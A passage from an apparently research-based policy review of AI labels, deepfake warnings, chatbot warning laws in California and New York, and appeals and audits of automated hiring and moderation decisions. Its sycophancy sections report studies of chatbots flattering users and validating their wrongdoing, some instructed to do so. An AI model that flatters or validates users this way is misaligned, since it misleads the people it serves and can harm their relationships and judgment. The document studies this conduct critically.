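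*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the same text to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody, and measured support for the policy before and after people read it.

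The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about 18% of the messages' influence. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or how willing they were to share them.

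Prior knowledge explains this result less well than it explains the chatbot result. Without a label, only 31% of participants thought an AI had written the message, and 39% thought a person had. Many people therefore learned something new from the label, and about 95% of those who saw it believed it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical arguments are credible whoever writes them, and that a label might matter more for a message built on personal stories. Their label may also have been unusually flattering because it described the AI as an expert, which ordinary platform labels do not.

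Some earlier research seems to contradict this finding. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written. But this result is about how persuasive the arguments seemed, and people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds.

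### Videos that viewers know are fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether warning people that a video is a deepfake fully removes its influence on them. The three experiments involved 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants read beforehand that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". The second experiment also included a real version of the video and a control version in which noise covered the confession.

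| What participants saw in the second experiment | Judged the official guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning that this video is a deepfake | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% |
| Real video, false warning that it is a deepfake | 65.8% |
| Control video, no warning | 10.4% |

The specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence (52%, calculated as (86.5 − 47.1) / (86.5 − 10.4)). This estimate is imprecise because each group had only 34 to 48 people, but the other experiments and a later study also found that warnings worked only partly. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments, in which undermining the credibility of the person in the video did not make the warning more effective.

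Disbelief in the warning explains only some of the remaining influence. Among people who had seen a warning and said the video was a deepfake, between 45% and 54% in each experiment still judged the person guilty because of the video. But this group included people who thought it was only "maybe" a deepfake, and someone who is unsure can reasonably give a video some weight. The scenario was also fictional, so participants knew almost nothing about the official apart from the video, and some may have treated his confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional framing could account for some of the influence. Viewers have other information about well-known politicians, so a deepfake of one might lose more of its influence once they know it is fake.

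The false warning also made people less likely to believe a real confession. A mistaken label on a genuine recording can therefore help the person it incriminates.

### Effects on unlabeled and accurate content

If a platform labels some fakes, viewers may conclude that everything without a label is real. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found a similar "implied truth effect" for fact-checkers' warnings. Headlines without a warning gained about a third as much credibility as flagged headlines lost.

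Pawelczyk and colleagues tested labels on AI-generated images in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. For two of the three groups, they labeled three of the six AI images. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

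Labeling an image reduced its perceived authenticity by about 0.09 points. An "AI-generated" label and a "misleading" label had nearly the same effect, but the "misleading" label also said that AI had made the image, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two approaches. Unlabeled images gained 0.019 points, about a fifth of what labeled images lost.

That gain isn't necessarily harmful. It was 0.024 points for real photographs, where greater trust is correct, and 0.011 points for unlabeled AI images, which was not statistically significant. Even if the full 0.019-point gain applied to unlabeled fakes, partial labeling could still do more good than harm. Suppose a platform labels 33 of 100 fakes, the share in the 2026 audit. The labeled fakes lose 33 × 0.09 ≈ 3.0 points of perceived authenticity, and the others gain 67 × 0.019 ≈ 1.3. The two effects balance when the platform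 labels about 17% of fakes. This calculation assumes that people see every fake equally often and that the gain for unlabeled images does not depend on how many labels people see. Labels will also miss the most harmful deepfakes if their creators remove the marks.

The evidence that labels make people doubt accurate content is more consistent. Altay and Gilardi found that people were more skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers assumed that AI had produced the story without human involvement. A label that explained what the AI had done, such as translating a reporter's article, might avoid some of this doubt, but more detail could also give readers more reasons to worry. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that not every AI disclosure in news writing reduces trust, but it describes a trade-off between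 readers' desire for transparency and their trust in the content.

### The cost of labeling one's own work

Article 50(4) relies on people to disclose their own use of AI, which can make others trust them less. In *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. The research paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that neither changing the wording of the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of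 trust.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes their use of AI. Disclosure therefore protects a person's reputation when

trust lost by disclosing < chance of exposure × trust lost through exposure

If disclosing AI use lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20%, and being found out would lower it by 40%, disclosing is worthwhile only when the chance of being found out is above 50%. Machine-readable marks can raise that chance, but platforms lower it again when they remove the marks from uploaded files.

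Labels may also reduce engagement with creators' posts. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* summarizes research that combined eight experiments with an analysis of a million TikTok posts. Posts that people knew to be AI-made received 7% to 8% fewer likes. People thought the creators had put in less effort, and the effect disappeared when the AI tool seemed difficult to use. Labels in the TikTok analysis were not assigned at random, so labeled posts may have differed in quality or subject.

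Audits give some idea of how often creators comply with labeling rules. TikTok and YouTube require creators to label realistic AI content, Instagram requires it for video and audio but not for still images, and X has no such rule. Creators had applied about 40% of the AI labels that the 2026 audit found on Instagram and TikTok, but this figure doesn't measure how often they labeled posts that needed it. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a more useful figure from an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that used AI agents to produce content. Creators had labeled 30% of the posts and disclosed AI use in the caption of another 12%, while TikTok had labeled 1%. Both audits were done too early to show much about Article 50(4), which took effect in August 2026, and neither could separate personal users, whom the law exempts, from businesses.

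### Few experiments record real clicks and shares

Very few randomized experiments have measured how AI labels affect what people share, watch or click on a live platform. The experiments on belief and persuasion relied on questionnaires, and those that covered sharing measured only people's intentions to share. They also directed people's attention to the labeled content. Even so, some participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, who each saw only one post, said they had not noticed the label at first.

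Labels can attract attention under good conditions. In the laboratory eye-tracking study *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), 30 participants made more and shorter fixations on labeled faces than on unlabeled ones. But a user scrolling on a phone may never see the label. In the 2026 audit, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which users must click to read.

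Outside researchers have difficulty running such experiments on commercial platforms. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that researchers can use only the features open to ordinary users, such as posting, messaging and advertising, and have little control over who sees the content. Many of the people affected also don't know they are part of a study, which makes consent difficult. The platforms could randomize their own labels much more easily, but they publish little about how the labels perform.

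*An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* is a registered trial that would provide the missing kind of evidence. It describes a randomized experiment on a major knowledge-sharing platform, with five groups and tags such as "Pure AI" and "Human-AI Collaborative". The researchers plan to record clicks and likes as well as readers' ratings of credibility. The registration contains no results.

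## Warnings about how chatbots behave

Identity notices and content labels tell people what produced a message. Other warnings describe how a chatbot tends to behave, for example that it may flatter its users or get facts wrong. Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, also remind people to take breaks and refer those in distress to crisis lines. These measures rely on people acting on what they know about a danger, often in the middle of a conversation they are enjoying.

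### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), that definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. Operators must tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

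A newer California law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, will soon replace the duties toward minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the three-hour reminder and introduces usage reminders, default time limits and measures against excessive flattery. The deletion takes effect with the law in January 2027, but the new duties don't start until July, so California will apparently have no break-reminder requirement for six months.

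The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) forbids operators to give minors a chatbot with any of 12 "unsafe" features, rather than requiring a warning. These features include outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Operators can provide them to adults after checking their age. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in October 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

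| Measure | Users covered | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral (SB 243) | Everyone | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Three-hour break reminder (SB 243) | Known minors | 1 January 2026 until the end of the year |
| Ban on flattery (S9051B) | Minors | From 1 January 2027 |
| Default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day (SB 1119) | Minors | From 1 July 2027 |
| Reasonable measures against excessive flattery (SB 1119) | Minors | From 1 July 2027 |

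New York already had a law covering companion chatbot users of all ages. According to a New York State Senate page, it requires a crisis referral protocol and reminders, at least once a day and in chats longer than three hours, that the user is not talking to a human.

### Warning people about flattery

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether a warning protects people from sycophancy. The paper cites SB 243 and S9051B as examples of growing interest in warning labels, although neither law requires a warning about flattery.

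The researchers recruited people online who had been in a dispute like one of four examples, such as a dispute over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each person talked to a version of GPT-4o about their own dispute for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be polite and empathic and to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. The analysis covers 2,610 people, or about 650 in each of four groups.

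The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group saw a banner that identified the chatbot as an AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw the same warning plus a sentence saying that such behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

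After the chat, participants rated the chatbot and how much they had been in the right. They also rated three statements about repairing the conflict, including "I should apologize for what happened." The table shows each banner's effect size (d) compared with no banner, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes.

| Outcome | AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
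|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 in either direction | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 in either direction | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 in either direction | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 in either direction | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
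| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, much like the identity disclosure in the experiment with the persuasive chatbot. Both flattery warnings significantly reduced how much people trusted the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and how likely they said they were to use it again. Neither warning significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they intended to repair the conflict.

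Even the significant effects were below 0.2 in magnitude, and some are less certain than reported. With about 650 people per group, an effect of −0.11 should give a p-value of about 0.05. For effects of that size from the longer warning, the paper reports p-values of 0.011 and 0.012, which seem too small.

### How much the warnings could have helped

The results do not rule out an effect of the warnings on people's judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest benefit that would matter. They would conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit that large. Only two of the six comparisons in the last two rows of the table clearly meet this standard, both for the intention to repair the conflict. The largest plausible benefit there was 0.14 for the AI notice and 0.09 for the longer flattery warning. For people's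 belief that they had been right, the intervals include benefits as large as 0.19 for the shorter flattery warning and 0.20 for the longer one.

A benefit of 0.20 standard deviations could be large or small, depending on how much flattery affects people without a warning. If flattery raises their belief that they were right by 0.5 standard deviations, a warning that lowers that belief by 0.20 would remove 40% of the effect. A reduction of 0.09, the estimate for the longer warning, would remove 18%. The true share can't be calculated from this experiment because every group talked to the flattering chatbot. Calculating it would have required another group with a chatbot that did not flatter.

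Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how it influences them. The data support this contrast less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The shorter flattery warning reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they had been right by 0.08. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the estimates are so close that the true effects could easily be the same size. The contrast is clearer for the longer warning, whose estimated effect on the intention to repair the conflict was almost exactly zero.

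It is also unclear how much people should have changed their minds. The disputes were real and ambiguous, and the researchers heard only one side, so they could not know who was in the wrong. Someone who had behaved well had good reason to ignore the warning. All the outcomes are self-reports given immediately after the chat. Nobody checked whether participants later apologized, or whether those who said they were less likely to use the chatbot again stayed away from it.

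### Why knowing about flattery may not be enough

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three explanations. Flattery may work through feelings that a warning does not change. Participants felt just as understood, validated and cared for with the warnings as without them, which supports this explanation. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that it affects them. Finally, a warning may make people think they understand the system, which can increase their reliance on it. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2010 marketing study by Chan and Sengupta, in which flattery influenced people even when they recognized it as insincere.

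The intent disclosure that halved a chatbot's persuasion was much more specific than these banners, because it named the position the chatbot would argue for. The flattery warning said only that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, so readers still had to decide whether they were wrong themselves. They also had a reason not to question themselves, since the chatbot was telling them what they wanted to hear. The dishonest advice in the die-rolling experiment was also what people wanted to hear, and disclosing its source did not detectably reduce its effect either.

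A more specific warning might work better, such as one saying that the chatbot has only the user's side of an argument and has been instructed to take that side. But commercial chatbots usually have no such instruction to disclose. Their tendency to flatter comes from training, and their developers may not know which answers it has affected.

Rathje and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and increased overconfidence. Their experiments covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) examined whether warnings help in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the warnings did not make the chatbot less able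 to make people overconfident about what they know. The problem may therefore extend beyond personal conflicts, where people have a reputation to defend.

### Error notices, break reminders and crisis referrals

Many chatbots display a notice that they may make mistakes. The notice can prevent harm only if users check answers they would otherwise have accepted. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether it works any better than the banners in their study, but they did not test the notice.

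Like a stated accuracy figure, an error notice doesn't show which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gets 5 of 100 answers wrong, and the notice leads a user to check ten more answers at random. Those checks will find half an error on average. If each check takes three minutes, it takes an average of an hour of checking to find each error. As users got used to the notice, they would probably find it hard to keep up even this much checking.

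Of the AI warnings described earlier, one that told people when to be careful reduced over-reliance, but a general call for skepticism did not help. A chatbot could therefore show a warning only for the types of question it often gets wrong, if its developer knows which those are.

A break reminder is easier to evaluate, because an operator can see whether the user stops chatting. But SB 243 does not require operators to record this, and it requires a reminder only every three hours, so many heavy users may never see one. For example, a teenager who chats for two hours after school and another two before bed would not trigger a reminder.

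Other designs interrupt people sooner or require more of them. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several from earlier research. In one, a dialog appears after 20 minutes and the user must choose whether to leave or continue. Another gradually obscures the screen after prolonged unintended use, which makes it harder to continue but gives people time to finish what they are doing. Users can ignore a simple reminder, so evidence that these designs work would not show that a reminder does.

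SB 1119's default time limits apply whether or not a child chooses to stop, and only a parent can change them. However, the two-hour daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a child can continue on a competitor's app. An operator could report a sharp fall in use while the child's total time with chatbots stayed the same.

By January 2028, operators must also test with children and parents whether safety features are easy to find and use. Those tests will show whether people notice a reminder, but not whether it leads children to spend less time chatting.

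Crisis referrals are meant to get people help, but the reports required by SB 243 won't measure whether they do. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referral notices they issued, and the state will publish data from those reports. Apart from that number, the reports may contain only the operator's protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. If two operators each issued 10,000 notices, their published counts would be identical even if 200 people contacted a crisis line after seeing one operator's notices and 2,000 did after seeing the other's.

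The count is also hard to interpret by itself, because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the software gets better at detecting distress, or if it raises more false alarms. The limit on what reports may contain helps protect users' privacy, but the number of people who followed the link would not identify anyone.

When an operator has good reason to believe that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, SB 1119 requires it to alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, let the child connect directly to a crisis line, or do both. With a direct connection, a distressed child wouldn't have to find and dial a number. The operator could also count how many children used the connection, but the count wouldn't show whether the calls helped.

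### Changing the chatbot instead

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that developers should also make chatbots less flattering. They suggest that a chatbot could present several perspectives on a conflict, or ask questions that help users think the conflict through before it offers any validation. They did not test either idea.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of personal conflicts and found that a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right than a chatbot that did not flatter. Changing the chatbot's behavior therefore affected the outcomes that the warnings did not reliably change. These were still stated intentions. Researchers had also instructed the flattering chatbot to take the user's side, so the difference may be larger than a developer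 could achieve by improving an ordinary commercial model.

Ordinary models could flatter users less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), which analyzes the same research, reports that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often, on average, than people's answers did. Developers can measure this from a model's answers alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* did so and found that the way users phrase their input affects how much a model flatters them. But a less flattering answer helps only if people accept it, and that has to be tested on people.

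A company that wants frequent visits has little reason to adopt either solution voluntarily. People trust flattering chatbots more and are more willing to use them again, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a competitor. In the banner experiment, warnings also made people say they were less likely to return. These incentives strengthen the case for a legal requirement.

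Legal requirements about flattery may not cover the chatbot's behavior in the banner experiment. California's SB 1119 refers to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context." The chatbot in the experiment was instructed to treat what the user had done as justified, which it could do without praising anyone. A chatbot that calmly tells a child that it was reasonable to lie to a friend might therefore comply with SB 1119. New York's ban on "flattery or sycophancy" is more likely to cover that answer, but the law defines neither word, so developers can't be sure how much agreement it allows.

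## Notices, appeals and audits in automated decisions

Unlike chatbot users, who can see a warning and close the app, rejected job applicants did not choose the software that scored them and may not know that the employer used any. Safeguards for people in that position rely on them to contest the decision, and often on firms to do more than the minimum.

Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified people. To be reconsidered, an applicant must learn that software was involved, see from an explanation what went wrong, and appeal. A reviewer must then recognize the mistake, and the employer must act on it, for example by offering an interview. If the shares who get through these five steps are 80%, 50%, 20%, 50% and 80%, then

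mistakes corrected = 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32

If reviewers recognized every mistake, this number would double to 64. If 60% of people appealed instead of 20%, it would triple to 96. An employer that checks only how well it handles appeals would therefore miss the larger problem, which is that most people don't appeal.

### What the law offers a rejected applicant

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organization to make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention explanations, but a non-binding recital adds a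 right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, call this wording too generic to show developers what would count as compliance.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not create a right to appeal.

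If a recruiter looked at an applicant's score before sending the rejection, the employer may say that the decision was not "solely" automated, which leaves the applicant with an explanation but no right under Article 22 to contest it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) also interpret "decision" broadly. They do not rule out that a platform makes a decision when it selects content to show a user, particularly if the consequences can be serious. On that reading, a jobs site that never shows someone a vacancy might have made a decision about them, but that person would get no rejection letter to prompt an appeal.

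Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, or 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below four-fifths suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum, so an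 employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply, though other discrimination laws still apply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the law does not require employers to offer an alternative to the tool, although some summaries of the law describe a right to opt out. Unless another law requires an alternative, for example for applicants with disabilities, the only guaranteed way to avoid the tool is not to apply.

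### Why a missing notice need not be a breach

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so the 18 published audits do not give a compliance rate. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. If the law covered 40 of the employers, 18 audits would mean that 45% had complied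 with the duty to publish, but if it covered 300, the rate would be 6%.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer without a visible notice might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might send notices by email or post, which the law allows, but the students submitted no applications and so could not have seen them. It might have put the notice somewhere hard to find. Other reasons would probably be breaches, such as using a covered tool without knowing about the law or withholding a finished audit. An outsider can't tell which of these reasons applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

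Applicants are affected in much the same way whether or not the employer broke the law. The students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in their searches, and only 31% of the documents they identified as audit reports were genuine. None of the genuine reports explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University's students, so compliance may differ in other parts of the job market.

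Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Such software often but not always includes automated scoring, so this gap doesn't measure non-compliance either.

### What the published audits leave out

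In the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers have good reason to publish only favorable results. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while withholding the audit risks a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, and only if the city finds out. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed a report with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

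Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 42 of 100 women, and 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. Without the last group, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 52 of 150 women, or 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.69. That is the extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a violation of the four-fifths rule.

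New York State's Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

Enforcement also starts with complaints from applicants, whom the notices often fail to reach. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached DCWP. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that few employers break the law. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

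### How developers respond to explanation rules

A right to an explanation helps people only if they can use the explanation they get. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy's wording, stated purpose and enforcement affect the explanations developers write. They recruited 194 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had worked or interned in the field. In a task of about eight hours, each student wrote explanations of an invented low-cost device that uses AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The explanations had to cover both the system in general and individual results.

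In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 124 students to six versions of a policy. Half of the versions contained one sentence asking for clear, accessible documentation and explanations. The others added a detailed list of requirements, such as stating the system's limits and writing at an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. The short and detailed policies each came in three forms: one said the purpose was to help people and AI work together, one said it was to preserve people's dignity, and one gave no purpose. The students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades. In the second experiment, a semester later, 70 students received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it.

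The policy's length and purpose made little difference. With 17 to 26 students per version, the experiment could have missed modest effects, but no version came close to producing what the policy required. Students mostly wrote what they already knew how to write. One gave a patient's result as a row of numbers showing how much individual pixels had contributed to it. Many claimed to have complied when they plainly had not, which casts doubt on rules that rely on firms to assess themselves.

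Grading raised compliance with most requirements, but often not by enough. Only 20% of the graded students reported which personal data the system had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The researchers judged that 88% of the explanations of individual results required machine-learning expertise in the first experiment, and 86% in the second. Grading clearly improved one aspect of quality, making explanations more likely to take account of how people would use the device. Across both experiments, only four explanations of individual results met the reading-level requirement.

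In the researchers' judgment, the policy therefore failed to give nurses and patients explanations they could use. The researchers did not show the explanations to nurses or patients, who might have understood more or less than expected. The students also lacked the access to clinicians, designers and compliance staff that a medical company's developers might have. The two experiments took place in different semesters, so the effect of grading is less certain than it would be in a randomized comparison. However, the second group complied no better than the first with the duty to name the responsible organization, which did not count toward its grades, and this supports an effect of grading.

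Article 86 also requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but doesn't specify how to provide them. An employer could respond as the students did, with a chart of the factors behind an applicant's score. The applicant would need a simpler explanation, such as that the software had misread a two-year degree as an unfinished four-year one.

### Removal explanations on Reddit

Content moderation offers evidence on how people behave after receiving an explanation, because platforms remove huge numbers of posts and record what users do next. In a study of 32 million Reddit posts, Jhaver and colleagues (2019) found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed.

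Chance is unlikely to account for the result in such a large sample, but Jhaver and colleagues did not randomly assign explanations. Moderators may have explained removals to newcomers who had made an honest mistake and silently deleted posts by spammers. The newcomers would then have had fewer removals later even without an explanation. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules, which could reduce later removals too. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers measured.

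The outcome also differs from what a rejected applicant needs, which is to have a mistaken decision corrected. Fewer later removals mean that users learned to follow the rules, or at least to avoid the moderators' attention, but not that anyone got a wrongly removed post restored. Similarly, an explanation from hiring software might teach applicants to write their next résumé to suit the software without correcting the original mistake.

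### How often people appeal and win

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Automattic's *Report Appeals* gives figures for just that company, which runs WordPress.com and Tumblr. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes at one of the independent bodies.

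| Appeals | Cases counted | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' internal appeals | 165 million | 30% |
| Automattic's internal appeals, including duplicates | 7,656 | 43% |
| Automattic's internal appeals, without duplicates | 6,215 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | 10,285 | 88% |

The last two rows differ so much because the platforms sent no content in 72% of cases, which the Centre then decided for the user by default. Counting those decisions as wins would make the system look far more effective than it is. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. Users sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but it received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150.

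The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure how often the original decisions were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly treated users appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 10 justified appeals and 18 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 36% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. The other 90 mistakes would go uncorrected.

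The Commission's announcement omits the share of all decisions that users appealed. Estimates have to come from older research, mostly on copyright, reviewed in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022). Users often contested fewer than 1% of removals, while in two samples of copyright complaints to Google, 28% and 37% of complaints were legally questionable. A questionable complaint can still concern a real infringement, but the gap is so wide that many people with a good case probably never appealed. Some may not have cared about the post, and others may have feared legal trouble or expected to lose.

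Fiala and Husovec tested outside appeals against content removals in a laboratory game in which some participants acted as platforms and others as creators. In the basic version, creators could pay to object to a removal, but a random device passed on only a quarter of their objections. In another version, creators could pay a fee to take the dispute to an outside body, and the platform had to refund it if the creator won. The outside appeal increased the number of correct final decisions without reducing the players' total profits. Most of the improvement came from creators who fought wrong decisions. The platforms' first decisions became more accurate only in simple cases.

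Unlike in the experiment, the outside body's decisions do not bind the platform under the EU's DSA. Users also pay nothing, and the platform covers the cost regardless of who wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this payment system rewards dispute bodies for handling many cases rather than for deciding them well. They write from experience with an industry partnership whose platforms pay these costs, so they have an interest in the question, but they are right that the experiment did not test free, non-binding appeals. A fee might discourage weak cases, but also people with strong cases and little money.

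The effort of complaining also matters. Meta agreed in November 2026 to make its tool for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). It must also make moderation decisions easier to challenge, and it has four months to make these changes. If appeals then rise sharply, that would suggest people had held back because of the old process rather than because they were satisfied with the decisions.

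### From an appeal to a corrected outcome

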